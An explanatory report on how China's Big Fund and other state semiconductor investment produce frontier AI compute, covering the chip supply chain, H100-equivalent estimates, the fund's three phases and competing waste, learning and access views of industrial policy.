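# How well state investment in semiconductors produces frontier AI compute

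## How AI compute is made and how states pay for it

State investment in semiconductors is public money spent on designing and making chips. Some governments want an industry and its jobs, while others increasingly want a supply that a rival cannot cut off. Much of the attention now goes to AI processors, which provide AI compute, the processing capacity companies use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI compute is capacity of the quality and quantity that the most capable models need. Training one of these models takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI.

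The largest state chip fund is China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It has raised about 687 billion yuan (roughly US$95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate) in three phases since 2014. How much frontier AI compute this money can produce depends partly on how the chips are made and partly on what the state gets in return.

### From design to data centre

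An AI chip begins as a design, which takes experienced engineers and specialised software (electronic design automation, or EDA) for laying out billions of transistors. The American company Nvidia leads in AI chips, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, is the leading Chinese designer. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

The factory, or fab, prints the design on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines do this layer by layer with ultraviolet light, and they need optics and light sources that very few firms can build. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of these machines and the only maker of the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) kind, which export controls keep out of China. Chinese fabs use the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can still print very fine features if the fab exposes the same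 layer several times, but the extra passes slow production and raise the cost and the risk of error.

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Making it takes a long sequence of deposition, etching and cleaning steps. The yield, or share of dies that work, tends to start low on a new process and improve with practice. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, 中芯国际 in Chinese) is the leader in mainland China. Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means more densely packed transistors, though it no longer measures any particular part of the transistor. A single die can be only about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one chip now place several dies side by side.

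High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic, where it holds data and feeds it to the processor. It is a vertical stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Making it requires a competent DRAM factory and equipment for stacking and bonding the layers. The main foreign suppliers to Chinese chip designers have been two South Korean companies, Samsung and the market leader, SK Hynix. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

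Packaging joins logic and memory on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because the thousands of connections between them are too fine for a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. This stage needs precise assembly and good parts, since one failed component can waste a package full of working ones. TSMC leads in packaging as well.

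Finally, the chips go into a data centre, which needs electricity, cooling and a network fast enough to keep thousands of processors supplied with data. American cloud and AI companies run the largest installations. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack at full speed. Huawei, whose individual chips are weaker, links 384 across 16 racks and plans systems of 8,192.

These stages do not add up the way budget lines do. Take a chip with Blackwell's recipe, and suppose a country can make L logic dies, H memory stacks and P packages in a year. If every part works, the number of finished chips is

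N = min(L/2, H/8, P).

With a million dies, two million memory stacks and plenty of packaging capacity, the country finishes 250,000 chips and leaves half of its dies unused. A second fab would produce more dies but wouldn't increase the number of finished chips. Memory is the binding constraint here because its shortage limits the total. In 2026, Epoch AI finds that HBM is the binding constraint for Huawei. The inputs a chip requires can be changed a little. Huawei appears to have built one version of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, around slower and more plentiful memory, which narrows its range of uses.

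### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Counting chips would be a poor way to compare countries, because one chip may do many times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI starts from each chip's total processing power, a figure that US export rules also use: peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For a mixture of chip types, with n of each type,

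H100-equivalents = sum of n × (processing power of that type ÷ processing power of an H100).

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about one quadrillion (10¹⁵) 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H100.

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 production are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, or about four times as many. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, or about 26 times as much. The gap between countries' installed stocks, which include imported chips and chips from earlier years, can be quite different.

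An H100-equivalent measures theoretical peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. These omissions bias comparisons in different directions. Leaving out memory understates the usefulness of Huawei's 950DT, which has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth. Some AI work, such as generating text word by word, depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone would trail Nvidia by a factor of nearly 200 in arithmetic and 71 in bandwidth.

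Software, by contrast, favors Nvidia. Its programming platform, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's CANN, so developers get more of the theoretical speed out of Nvidia's chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, the training run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Networking is harder to judge. Huawei's big systems pool a lot of processing power, but data moving between distant chips has to cross shared links that may become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the systems. The unit is good enough for gaps as wide as the present one, but it would be unreliable for judging which of two roughly equal countries was ahead.

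### The instruments of support

A grant is the simplest way for a state to pay. The company receives money, normally on conditions, and doesn't repay it. A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill in proportion to what it spends on something like a new fab, so the company chooses the project and the state pays part of the cost. A company must repay a cheap loan with interest, so the loan costs the state the interest it forgoes plus the risk of default. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 combined these methods. *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) reports US$39 billion in grants and US$75 billion in loans and guarantees. Adding the two would overstate the subsidy, since most of the lending should be repaid.

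A state can also buy the finished chips, or require public bodies to buy them. Public money then goes only to companies that have chips to sell. This keeps the state from paying for factories that never work, but it does little for a company that still has to build its factory.

An equity fund buys shares, which gives the state a claim on a company's value that a grant would not. Suppose a state pays 10 billion yuan for a fifth of a chipmaker. If the company's value later reaches 100 billion, the state can sell its stake for 20 billion and invest again, but if the value falls to 10 billion, the stake is worth only 2 billion. A large programme therefore looks cheaper when it is funded through equity rather than grants, and sometimes it is. The size of a fund is a poor measure of the subsidy it provides, which depends on how much worse the state's terms are than those a private investor would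 have accepted.

A state that owns a big stake in a weak company may find no buyer for it, and must then write off the money or put in more. Managers who expect more money have less reason to avoid losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint. *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, noted that the fund's investors want returns but chipmakers struggle to earn profits.

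China does much of its industrial investing through government guidance funds, which exist at every level of government. These funds buy equity in favoured industries and are meant to attract private money. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) describes three new regional funds of more than 50 billion yuan each, which form one layer of a three-tier national structure. Shanghai has its own chip funds alongside the Big Fund.

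环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*, an article on the Global Times group's Chinese website, credits Phase I of the Big Fund with mobilising over 500 billion yuan, about 3.6 yuan for each yuan of its own. But that total includes local funds, many of them public, so a good part of it is also state money. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the money would have gone into chips anyway.

### The Big Fund

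The Big Fund is a set of companies, one for each phase, whose shareholders are nearly all state bodies or state-owned firms. The best record of Phase I's shareholders is 中芯国际's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), which SMIC filed when it bought assets from the fund. The Ministry of Finance holds 36.47%, an investment arm of China Development Bank 22.29%, the national tobacco company 11.14% and a Beijing development-zone investor 10.13%. Telecom operators and other local investors hold most of the rest. Formally, the fund has no controlling shareholder. Two stakes of about 0.1% each belong to companies in the Unigroup and San'an groups, which also received some of the fund's largest investments.

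A separate company, Sino IC Capital (华芯投资), manages the money and owns 0.12% of Phase I. It was the sole manager of Phases I and II. When Phase III was set up without Sino IC Capital as a shareholder, the brokerage CITIC Securities guessed that the new phase might use several managers. Phase III now invests through several separate partnerships.

The mix of owners has changed with each phase. According to CITIC, the central government was the largest source of money in Phase I, local state companies supplied 64.17% of Phase II, and six state-owned commercial banks hold 33.14% of Phase III, more than any other group. TechNode (2024) lists 19 shareholders for Phase III, including the Ministry of Finance with 17.44% (60 billion yuan) and the four biggest banks with 6.25% each (21.5 billion yuan).

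| Phase | Founded | Capital raised (billion yuan) | Timetable | Purpose as announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.72 | Five years to invest, five to exit | Build up design, manufacture, packaging and testing |
| II | 2019 | 204.15 | Five years to invest, five to exit | Core equipment and key components; a secure supply chain |
| III | May 2024 | 344.00 | Banks pay in over ten years; investment period probably as long | "Chokepoint" links that foreign controls can cut |

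The three phases' capital adds up to 686.87 billion yuan. Phase III accounts for 344 billion, slightly more than the other two combined (342.87 billion). Other published totals differ mostly because of Phase I, which raised 138.72 billion but had a registered capital of 98.72 billion, and some accounts use the smaller number. According to a filing by SMIC (中芯国际), Phase I cut its registered capital to 80.72 billion in December 2025, which funds usually do to return capital to their owners. DQ India's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn* puts the registered capital of all three phases at more than 620 billion, probably because it counts the reduced Phase I, which brings the sum to 628.87 billion. All of these totals are money raised or promised, and Phase III in particular has not spent its 344 billion, since its bank shareholders have until 2034 to pay in.

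The Big Fund's exits have also fallen behind schedule. Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink wrote in a TechNode opinion piece that Phase I planned to exit its investments between 2019 and 2024 and might hold some of them longer. One of the larger investments was 10.4 billion yuan in SMIC North, a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. In 2026 SMIC bought out that stake with newly issued shares of its own. *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that the deal gave the fund that position. Nearly twelve years after its founding, the fund had exchanged one holding for another that it can sell more easily.

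Spending has not always matched its stated purpose. By CITIC's figures, Phase I put 63% into manufacturing, 20% into design, 10% into packaging and testing, and 7% into equipment and materials, which fits a plan to build up the industry broadly. Phase II was supposed to favour equipment, but by Randall's count it had invested 86.9 billion yuan by the summer of 2022, with 55 billion going to foundries and about half a billion to equipment. Two years later, CITIC cited data showing about 10% going to equipment and materials combined and 70% still going to wafer manufacturing. Fabs are very expensive, and equipment makes up about 80% of their cost, so some of the money reaches toolmakers as orders, but this helps Chinese toolmakers only if the fabs buy Chinese tools.

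### Phase III's turn towards the chokepoints

Phase III looks more like a response to export controls. In 2024, the Global Times reporter 倪 wrote in *注册资本3440亿元!国家大基金三期来了,目标对准“卡脖子”环节* that it targeted the links in the supply chain where foreigners have China "by the neck". TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reported three lines of investment: advanced packaging and reusable chip designs; equipment and materials; and AI computing chips.

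The fund has been most active in equipment and materials. One partnership, Guotou Jixin, put 450 million yuan into a spin-off of the toolmaker Piotech that develops machines for bonding the layers of HBM, an investment that directly targets the memory shortage. The same partnership bought 53.33%, or about 800 million yuan, of a 1.5 billion yuan share issue by the equipment company AMEC, according to 钛媒体's *中微公司：配募获大基金三期支持，战略收购杭州众硅圆满收官*. Among chip designers, the fund has backed YunSilicon, which makes networking chips for computing clusters, and TsingMicro, which makes AI chips that compute inside the memory.

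TrendForce's article presents all this as a shift away from funding mature fabs, which seems accurate for the number of deals but not for the amount of money. In December 2025 SMIC announced a capital increase of US$7.778 billion for SMIC South, and TrendForce reported that Phase III was joining it. Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) notes that SMIC South runs SMIC's 7 nm process, which makes it about as relevant to AI processors as any Chinese fab. According to a translated copy of the announcement on Webull, Phase III's share of the enlarged company is 8.361%. If Phase III paid the same price as the other investors, that share cost about US$1.8 billion (some 13 billion yuan), nearly thirty times the Piotech deal.

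The fund also still invests in older technology. 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a Phase III partnership had taken 15% of a new Hua Hong fab in Wuxi with a registered capital of US$4.17 billion. That share corresponds to about US$625 million. Hua Hong plans to process 55,000 wafers a month there for speciality chips, a market that relies mainly on mature nodes. A local fund and a policy-bank vehicle also bought stakes, and it is typical for several of these instruments to fund a single project.

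Phase III also finances a national AI fund set up in January 2025. The fund has 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year horizon, and Phase III, its only limited partner, provides 60 billion of the total, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company, manages the fund. The 60 billion comes out of Phase III's 344 billion, so adding the two funds together would count it twice. About 17% of the largest chip fund will therefore go to a fund whose remit extends well beyond chips. An official who oversees the AI fund named algorithms, data, applications and robots among its areas of interest (The Star, 2025).

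### Profit, capability and compute

This kind of investment can produce profitable companies, chipmaking capability or frontier AI compute, and it can easily produce one without the others. The fund's profit depends on what it paid for its shares and what it can sell them for. A rising stock market can make a holding in SMIC look very profitable in a year when SMIC's production hardly changes.

Capability means that the country's factories can make things they could not make before, or make more than they did. The Wuxi fab and a domestic machine for bonding memory would both count, even if neither earned its investors much. Capability also matters to a government that fears being cut off, regardless of its effect on AI. Most of the world's chips go into phones, cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and China's chip exports alone came to US$201.9 billion in 2025, according to People's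 Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

Frontier AI compute is the most demanding goal because it needs every stage of the chain at once: dense logic, HBM, packaging, a fast network and software that keeps the processors busy. A fund could improve four of these and barely increase total compute if the fifth remained inadequate. The five-year plan that the Chinese government released in September 2026 lists breakthroughs along the whole chip chain first among its tasks for basic industrial strength. It also promises support for AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the number of chips is not a measure of computing power. 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would provide about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or less than half a percent of the compute Nvidia is likely to ship in 2026.

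## Three views of what state chip investment can do

A state with enough money can build a fab and fill it with whatever machines other countries will sell, but people disagree about what the fab will then produce. Some expect most of the money to be wasted. Others think persistent spending does build an industry, though slowly and at a loss for many years. A third group thinks the outcome depends on access to foreign technology, for which money is a poor substitute. The 344 billion yuan in the Big Fund's third phase would buy very different amounts of AI compute depending on which view is right, although most writers who favor one view concede something to the others.

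### The waste view

The case for expecting waste has four premises:

1. Officials cannot tell in advance which chip companies will succeed.
2. A state that has backed a company finds it hard to let the company fail, so weak companies survive and their managers count on a rescue.
3. Political targets reward announcements, and an official can announce a new fab years before anyone learns whether it works.
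4. Money and skilled engineers are limited, so weak companies take them away from stronger ones.

If all four hold, a bigger budget mostly produces more waste. Harjani (2024), in *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry*, asks why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan learned to make advanced chips while China, a larger and more powerful state, did not. Harjani attributes the difference to the balance between the state and private companies. Many ministries and local governments must agree on Chinese chip policy, often with none able to overrule the rest, and each bends the central plan towards its own goals. Too much of the money then ends up with "paper tigers", the political scientist Douglas Fuller's term for companies that have official support and alarm foreign analysts although their technology is mostly fictitious.

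The libertarian Cato Institute's *Chinese Industrial Policy* accepts that industrial policy sometimes produces a world-class company, but argues that failures are far more numerous, in semiconductors as elsewhere, and very expensive. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren made a similar argument in the Taipei Times in 2022, while granting that the Big Fund had produced substantial results.

The evidence on whether officials can pick winners is fairly unfavourable. Branstetter, Li and Ren, in *Picking Winners?*, found that between 2007 and 2018 the Chinese companies receiving more subsidy tended to be less productive. But some of those subsidies were for employment, and the study covers listed companies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about chip funds. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that cities tended to support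 industries in which they already had some advantage, which suggests that officials were not choosing blindly. But many cities also copied other cities' policies, and companies in the copying cities had lower revenue, profit and productivity.

Announced investment totals can far exceed the money available. In 2015 Hubei Province set up the Yangtze River Industry Fund with 40 billion yuan of its own. According to Shuli Ren's column in the Taipei Times, the aim was to raise 200 billion yuan for a group of smaller funds, which would then attract a further 1 trillion, nearly a third of the province's annual output. The plan relied heavily on debt, because much of the outside money came from banks' investment products and from local-government companies that had borrowed it.

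The sums are big enough for the fourth premise to matter. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that support for all favoured sectors costs about 4% of GDP a year. The Chinese government seems to be somewhat worried about waste too. RAND, an American research organisation, interprets the government's plans for 2026 to 2030 as an attempt to maintain industrial support while curbing wasteful local incentives.

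### The soft budget constraint

The premise about rescues goes back to the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who first set it out in 1976. An ordinary company can't keep spending more than it earns. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes what happens when someone else, typically a paternalistic state, will cover the excess, for example through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely a company thinks such help is, the softer its constraint. Such companies respond less to prices and become less efficient. Kornai's cases were Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, though he saw milder forms in mixed economies too.

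A small calculation shows how an expected rescue changes a company's decisions. Suppose a chipmaker is considering a project with a 40% chance of earning 10 billion yuan and a 60% chance of losing 10 billion. The average result is a loss of 2 billion, and a company that bears its own losses would turn the project down. Let p be the probability that the state covers the loss. The company's average result, in billions of yuan, is now

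0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 = 6p − 2,

which is positive as soon as p is above one third. The project still destroys 2 billion yuan on average, but it has become attractive to the company because the state bears enough of the loss.

Each rescue can be sensible on its own. Roland (2018), in *Soft Budget Constraint*, explains that economists now mostly treat bailouts as a commitment problem, in which an investor would like to rule out a bailout in advance but grants one when the time comes. If a half-built fab has used up 20 billion yuan, needs 5 billion more, and will be worth 8 billion when finished, then finishing it is the right decision, even though the project as a whole loses 17 billion. Managers who expect to be rescued have less reason to be careful with the first 20 billion. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, adds that officials who supervise a failing state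 company would rather keep it running and gamble on a recovery than sell it, because selling it would mean admitting their own failure.

In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) insisted that single bailouts do not create a soft budget constraint, which develops only when companies come to expect bailouts. So an outsider who sees the Big Fund put more money into a struggling chipmaker can't tell from that alone whether the chipmaker's budget constraint is soft.

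The Big Fund makes no general promise to cover losses and tends to be a passive shareholder, but its backing carries prestige that helps companies borrow. Shuli Ren's Taipei Times column gives the example of Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the fund's partners, which borrowed until its net debt exceeded its equity. Unigroup defaulted in 2020, which suggests that there were limits to how far the state would cover its debts.

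If the waste view is right, the funds should earn poor returns and the same weak companies should keep asking for more money. Doubling the budget should produce much less than double the output. Harjani's version also implies private companies should do better than those closest to the state.

### The learning view

The more hopeful case also has four premises:

1. The cost of making a chip falls as a company accumulates production.
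2. A newcomer therefore has higher costs than its established rivals, and loses money if it sells at their prices.
3. Private investors may not carry these losses for long enough, particularly if other companies will share the benefit.
4. A state can carry them, or can supply the customers, until the newcomer's costs are competitive.

Chipmakers then gain experience in return for the early losses. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, applies this argument to China, where local governments subsidise the whole chain from materials and chip design to the phones, cars and AI servers that use the chips. Subsidised buyers order more chips, chipmakers expand to supply them, and costs fall as volume grows. Ho accepts that many of the subsidised companies are uncompetitive. But falling prices and competition push the better ones to cut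 costs, and the winners may eventually get the central government's support as well.

Institut Montaigne's *China Trends #24* (2025), from a French think tank, compares Chinese chip policy to a steamroller and stresses the same mixture of central direction and local competition. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* credits guidance funds with a crucial role in electric vehicles and 5G, and the Big Fund with anchoring national champions along the chip supply chain. These are arguments from China's record in several industries. The economic mechanism behind them is learning by doing, which has a standard formula:

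c(Q) = c₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Q is the number of wafers a company has made so far, and c(Q) is the cost of making one more. c₀ is that cost after the first Q₀ wafers, and b measures how fast the company learns. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 22% corresponds to a b of about 0.36.

Suppose a leader has made 16 million wafers and a follower has made 1 million of the same kind. The leader is four doublings ahead, so at a 22% learning rate the follower's unit cost is 1/0.78⁴, or about 2.7, times the leader's.

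The formula can also be used to estimate the cost of catching up. Suppose the follower's cost starts at $10,000 a wafer, while the leader's stays at $3,700 and the leader sells at that price, which the follower has to match. By the time the follower has also made 16 million wafers, it has lost about $21 billion, more than half of it on the first 3 million of the 15 million extra wafers. The prices are invented and the total excludes the cost of the fab, but losses are generally heaviest at the beginning. At the end, the company breaks even on each new wafer but has repaid none of the $21 billion the state lost in gaining this capability.

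In practice, the leader keeps producing too. If both companies' accumulated output grows by the same percentage each year, the follower's cost keeps falling, but the leader's cost stays at 37% of it. State money closes the gap only if it makes the follower's accumulated output grow faster than the leader's. A new process node partly resets the leader's advantage because no company has made wafers on it yet, but the leader usually starts production on it first.

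### What the 22% measures

The 22% figure comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, who used a quarterly survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body. Companies that design chips but own no fabs reported how many wafers they had ordered and what they had paid. The data exclude memory chips, contain 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, and cover about a fifth of the wafers such companies buy worldwide. The survey records the foundry's country but not its name, so the researchers treated each country as one supplier, roughly TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for mainland China.

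The survey contains prices but no production costs, so the researchers inferred costs using a model of demand. They assumed that each supplier maximises its profit over time, taking into account that making a wafer today lowers the cost of making later ones. They then estimated how the inferred costs changed with experience, after adjusting for wages, the complexity of the wafers, and average differences between countries, technologies and quarters.

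"Experience" has a special meaning in this work. For each country and technology it is an index, approximately

H = own output in this technology + 0.18 × own output in other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output in this technology,

with all outputs accumulated since the start of the data. The 22.3% is the fall in the cost of one more wafer when H doubles, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.4% to 27.9%. A foundry that doubles only its own output in one technology will usually see a smaller fall, because the rest of H has not doubled. When Goldberg and colleagues left everything except own output in the same technology out of the index, they estimated a learning rate of only 4.5%. Including the supplier's other technologies raised it to 12.4%, and including other countries' output raised it to 22.3%.

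Prices of 90 nm wafers show why the difference is so large. The pioneers, Taiwan and Japan, started with high prices that fell quickly. China entered later, at a lower price that then fell slowly. If a model leaves out learning across borders, China's slow price decline implies that foundries learn little. Once such learning is included, the low starting price can be explained by what others had already worked out. The researchers could not rule out that the Chinese state may have subsidised the first years of production until costs came down. But follower countries generally entered at lower prices than the pioneers, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely. Changing the assumptions about how suppliers compete made almost no difference to the estimate.

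The 0.14 matters a great deal for a follower because, although a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own wafer as from a foreign one, there are often more than seven times as many wafers abroad. In the example above, the leader's index (leaving aside other technologies) is 16 + 0.14 × 1 = 16.14, and the follower's is 1 + 0.14 × 16 = 3.24. With foreign learning counted, the leader is only a little over two doublings ahead, and its cost is 56% of the follower's instead of 37%. If the follower had learned nothing from abroad, its costs would be about 50% higher.

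The estimate doesn't directly cover Chinese production on the nodes that AI processors need, because the data end in 2019, before SMIC made chips at 7 nm. The data also exclude memory chips, so they can't show how fast a company learns to make HBM. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) cites an older study of ordinary DRAM by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that unit costs fell 20% per doubling of output between 1974 and 1992. That study is a closer comparison for HBM, though HBM also requires stacking and bonding, which are separate skills.

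A high learning rate isn't enough to justify state investment. A company that keeps all the benefit of its experience has enough reason to invest in gaining it, and Goldberg and colleagues found signs that TSMC, the market leader, invests this way. They estimate that wafers from Taiwan would typically have cost 9% more if TSMC had ignored the future savings from producing more. A company trying to catch up therefore faces a rival that is also investing in experience, using its own profits. The case for state money needs another reason, such as investors' impatience, benefits that spread to other domestic companies, or a wish for supplies that nobody can cut off. Benefits that spread abroad weaken the case, since taxpayers then help foreign competitors.

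If the learning view is right, the Big Fund's early results should be poor. Yields should then rise and unit costs fall as output accumulates, and mature chips should become competitive before advanced ones. Ending the funding halfway should waste most of what the state has already spent.

### The access view

The third case starts from technology that the state does not have:

1. No country other than the United States has built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.
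2. A small number of companies in the United States and allied countries control the frontier technology, so their governments can withhold it.
3. Money can't replace it quickly, because a substitute takes years to develop and the frontier moves on in the meantime.
4. A country without access can still buy more capacity for chips it already knows how to make, but these fall further behind in quality.

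The first premise is a finding from Goldberg and colleagues' history of the industry. Japan's trade ministry negotiated licences for Japanese companies, Korean conglomerates formed alliances with American ones, and a public laboratory in Taiwan worked with the American company RCA. All three states also gave their chipmakers a lot of support, as China did. Chinese leaders sought joint ventures with foreign chip companies from the 1980s onwards but repeatedly failed to get the partners they wanted. The political scientist John Minnich, whose work Goldberg and colleagues rely on, attributes this to weak bargaining power. Until the 2010s, much of China's demand for chips came from factories making goods for export, so foreign chipmakers had less reason to trade their technology for access to the Chinese market. China was able to demand such trades in cars and wind turbines, and did so.

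The researchers doubt that a shortage of money explains the difference. By their rough count, China announced or spent US$42 on chip support between 2010 and 2022 per US$1,000 of annual GDP, and South Korea US$51. This comparison is weaker than it looks because nearly all of the Korean total is a US$72 billion package from 2021, long after Korean companies had reached the frontier. The Chinese figure depends on press estimates of provincial spending that only the firm compiling them can check.

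The historical pattern is striking but rests on few cases. All the countries that caught up had both foreign technology and state support, so their histories don't show what either would have done alone. Access was probably necessary for them, but they were much smaller than China. The one exception to the pattern, the United States, also fits the access view poorly, because its industry relied on state demand as it grew. The US military bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965. Access is a matter of degree, and China has never been without foreign technology, since its fabs run largely on imported machines.

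*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, responds to the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire argues that controls on chipmaking equipment hold SMIC at 7 nm, a node Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020, so Huawei's designs can improve only slowly while Nvidia's keep moving to better processes. He calculated from the two companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027.

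Huawei's answer is to make more chips. McGuire assumed that it would make 4 million in 2027, which he considered very generous, and found that these would supply only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, down from 5% in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply just under 4%, close to the figure for that year in McGuire's scenario. His arithmetic has held up well so far, but it doesn't prove that the equipment controls are the cause of the gap. If HBM is currently the limit on Huawei's production, as Epoch AI finds, better lithography machines alone would add few finished chips.

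McGuire recommends keeping the controls. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a more guarded case. Harithas describes the controls as half of a strategy. They slow China while the other half, American industrial policy, moves the frontier further away. In the near term China can get around this by pooling its chips, because it needs only one laboratory with enough compute to match the biggest American training runs, which used around 100,000 processors when Harithas wrote. He expects pooling to stop working once a single frontier model needs millions of processors, perhaps by 2030.

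Harithas also takes seriously the possibility that the frontier will move to technology the controls don't cover. In the 1980s IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because optical methods seemed close to their limit, but optical methods won. Huawei is reportedly developing its own EUV machine, and China has reason to look for AI methods that need less computing. The third premise is therefore that controls can hold a country back for years, not that they can do so permanently, and the CSIS paper's argument requires only the delay.

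Harjani rejects the view that limited access to foreign technology is enough to explain why China has not caught up. The American controls were never a complete ban, and by his figures the US government approved almost 70% of export licence applications involving blacklisted Chinese companies in 2022, after 88% in 2021 and 94% in 2020. But the approval rate was falling, and it gives an application for an ordinary component the same weight as one for a machine that only one company makes. Companies also seldom apply for licences they are sure to be refused. Harjani's argument is stronger for the years before the controls, when China had plenty of money and could buy foreign equipment more easily but still did not catch up.

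If the access view is right, Chinese progress should follow changes in export rules more closely than changes in funding. Progress should be slowest where China has no domestic substitute for an imported machine. Heavy state funding should produce many more chips on nodes that Chinese fabs have already mastered.

### Where the views fit together

Waste and learning can easily occur together. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *Industrial Policy*, found both in Chinese shipbuilding, where state support greatly raised the country's world market share but also left a fragmented industry with idle capacity. A programme can also be worthwhile even if most of its investments fail. If a fund invests 10 billion yuan in each of ten companies, nine go bankrupt and its stake in the tenth becomes worth 150 billion, the fund has gained 50 billion. Goldberg and colleagues therefore argue that analysts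 should judge a fund like the Big Fund by its whole portfolio.

The two conflict on one point, however. Learning requires production to accumulate somewhere, and local governments that each want their own chipmaker will spread it across many firms. If 16 foundries have each made 1 million wafers and learn nothing from each other, each has costs 2.7 times as high as a single foundry that has made 16 million. It is unclear how much Chinese foundries learn from each other, and the 2026 estimate doesn't measure this because it treats all of China as one supplier. A soft budget constraint could also slow learning, since a manager who expects a rescue has less reason to work for a few more points of yield. Ho thinks the benefits of competition between localities outweigh these drawbacks, but also notes that the central government keeps pushing for consolidation, which suggests that it is less sure.

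In the early years, a company that is learning looks almost the same as one surviving on bailouts, because both lose money and receive more funding. The difference is in their unit costs, which fall as output grows at the company that is learning but fall little or not at all at the other. Chinese chipmakers rarely publish unit costs or yields on advanced nodes, so much of the public debate relies on substitutes such as share prices, subsidies and teardowns of finished products.

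The 0.14 in the index, which connects learning to access, measures how much foundries learned from abroad in years when designers and toolmakers worked with foundries in many countries. An improvement that TSMC worked out with ASML, for example, could reach other foundries through ASML's later machines. Goldberg and colleagues could not identify which channels of learning mattered most, but they point out that all of them depend on companies' willingness to share, and that companies can exclude a country. If they excluded China, its chipmakers would have to pay for lessons they used to get partly for free, and a given amount of state money would produce less progress, though still some.

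Money can also help China gain access to foreign suppliers. China's bargaining power with them increased as its home market grew, and the researchers cite this as one reason why policy since the Big Fund's launch in 2014 has looked more promising than earlier attempts. Where export controls block purchases from these suppliers, the state can pay Chinese companies to develop the missing machines. Those companies also have to learn from experience, and they start with little of it.

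The disagreement between the waste and access views is the hardest to resolve, because both predict disappointing results from heavy spending. Goldberg and colleagues note that the Chinese state has been very good at absorbing foreign technology in other industries, which is hard to explain if its officials simply waste the money they are given. Harjani replies that cars are a poor comparison because chip technology advances so much faster that a latecomer has little time to recover from a mistake. Both views could be right, since bad investments and missing machines both set chipmakers back in an industry that advances this quickly.

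### The factual questions that divide them

Whether the Big Fund has made money is only limited evidence about which of the three views is right. The learning view allows for long losses, and a rising stock market could hide a lot of waste.

Losses from fraud and failed projects bear more directly on the waste view. They are stronger evidence for it if they make up a large share of the money invested and if the people responsible received more state money afterwards. A few notorious bankruptcies among hundreds of investments would be consistent with any of the three views.

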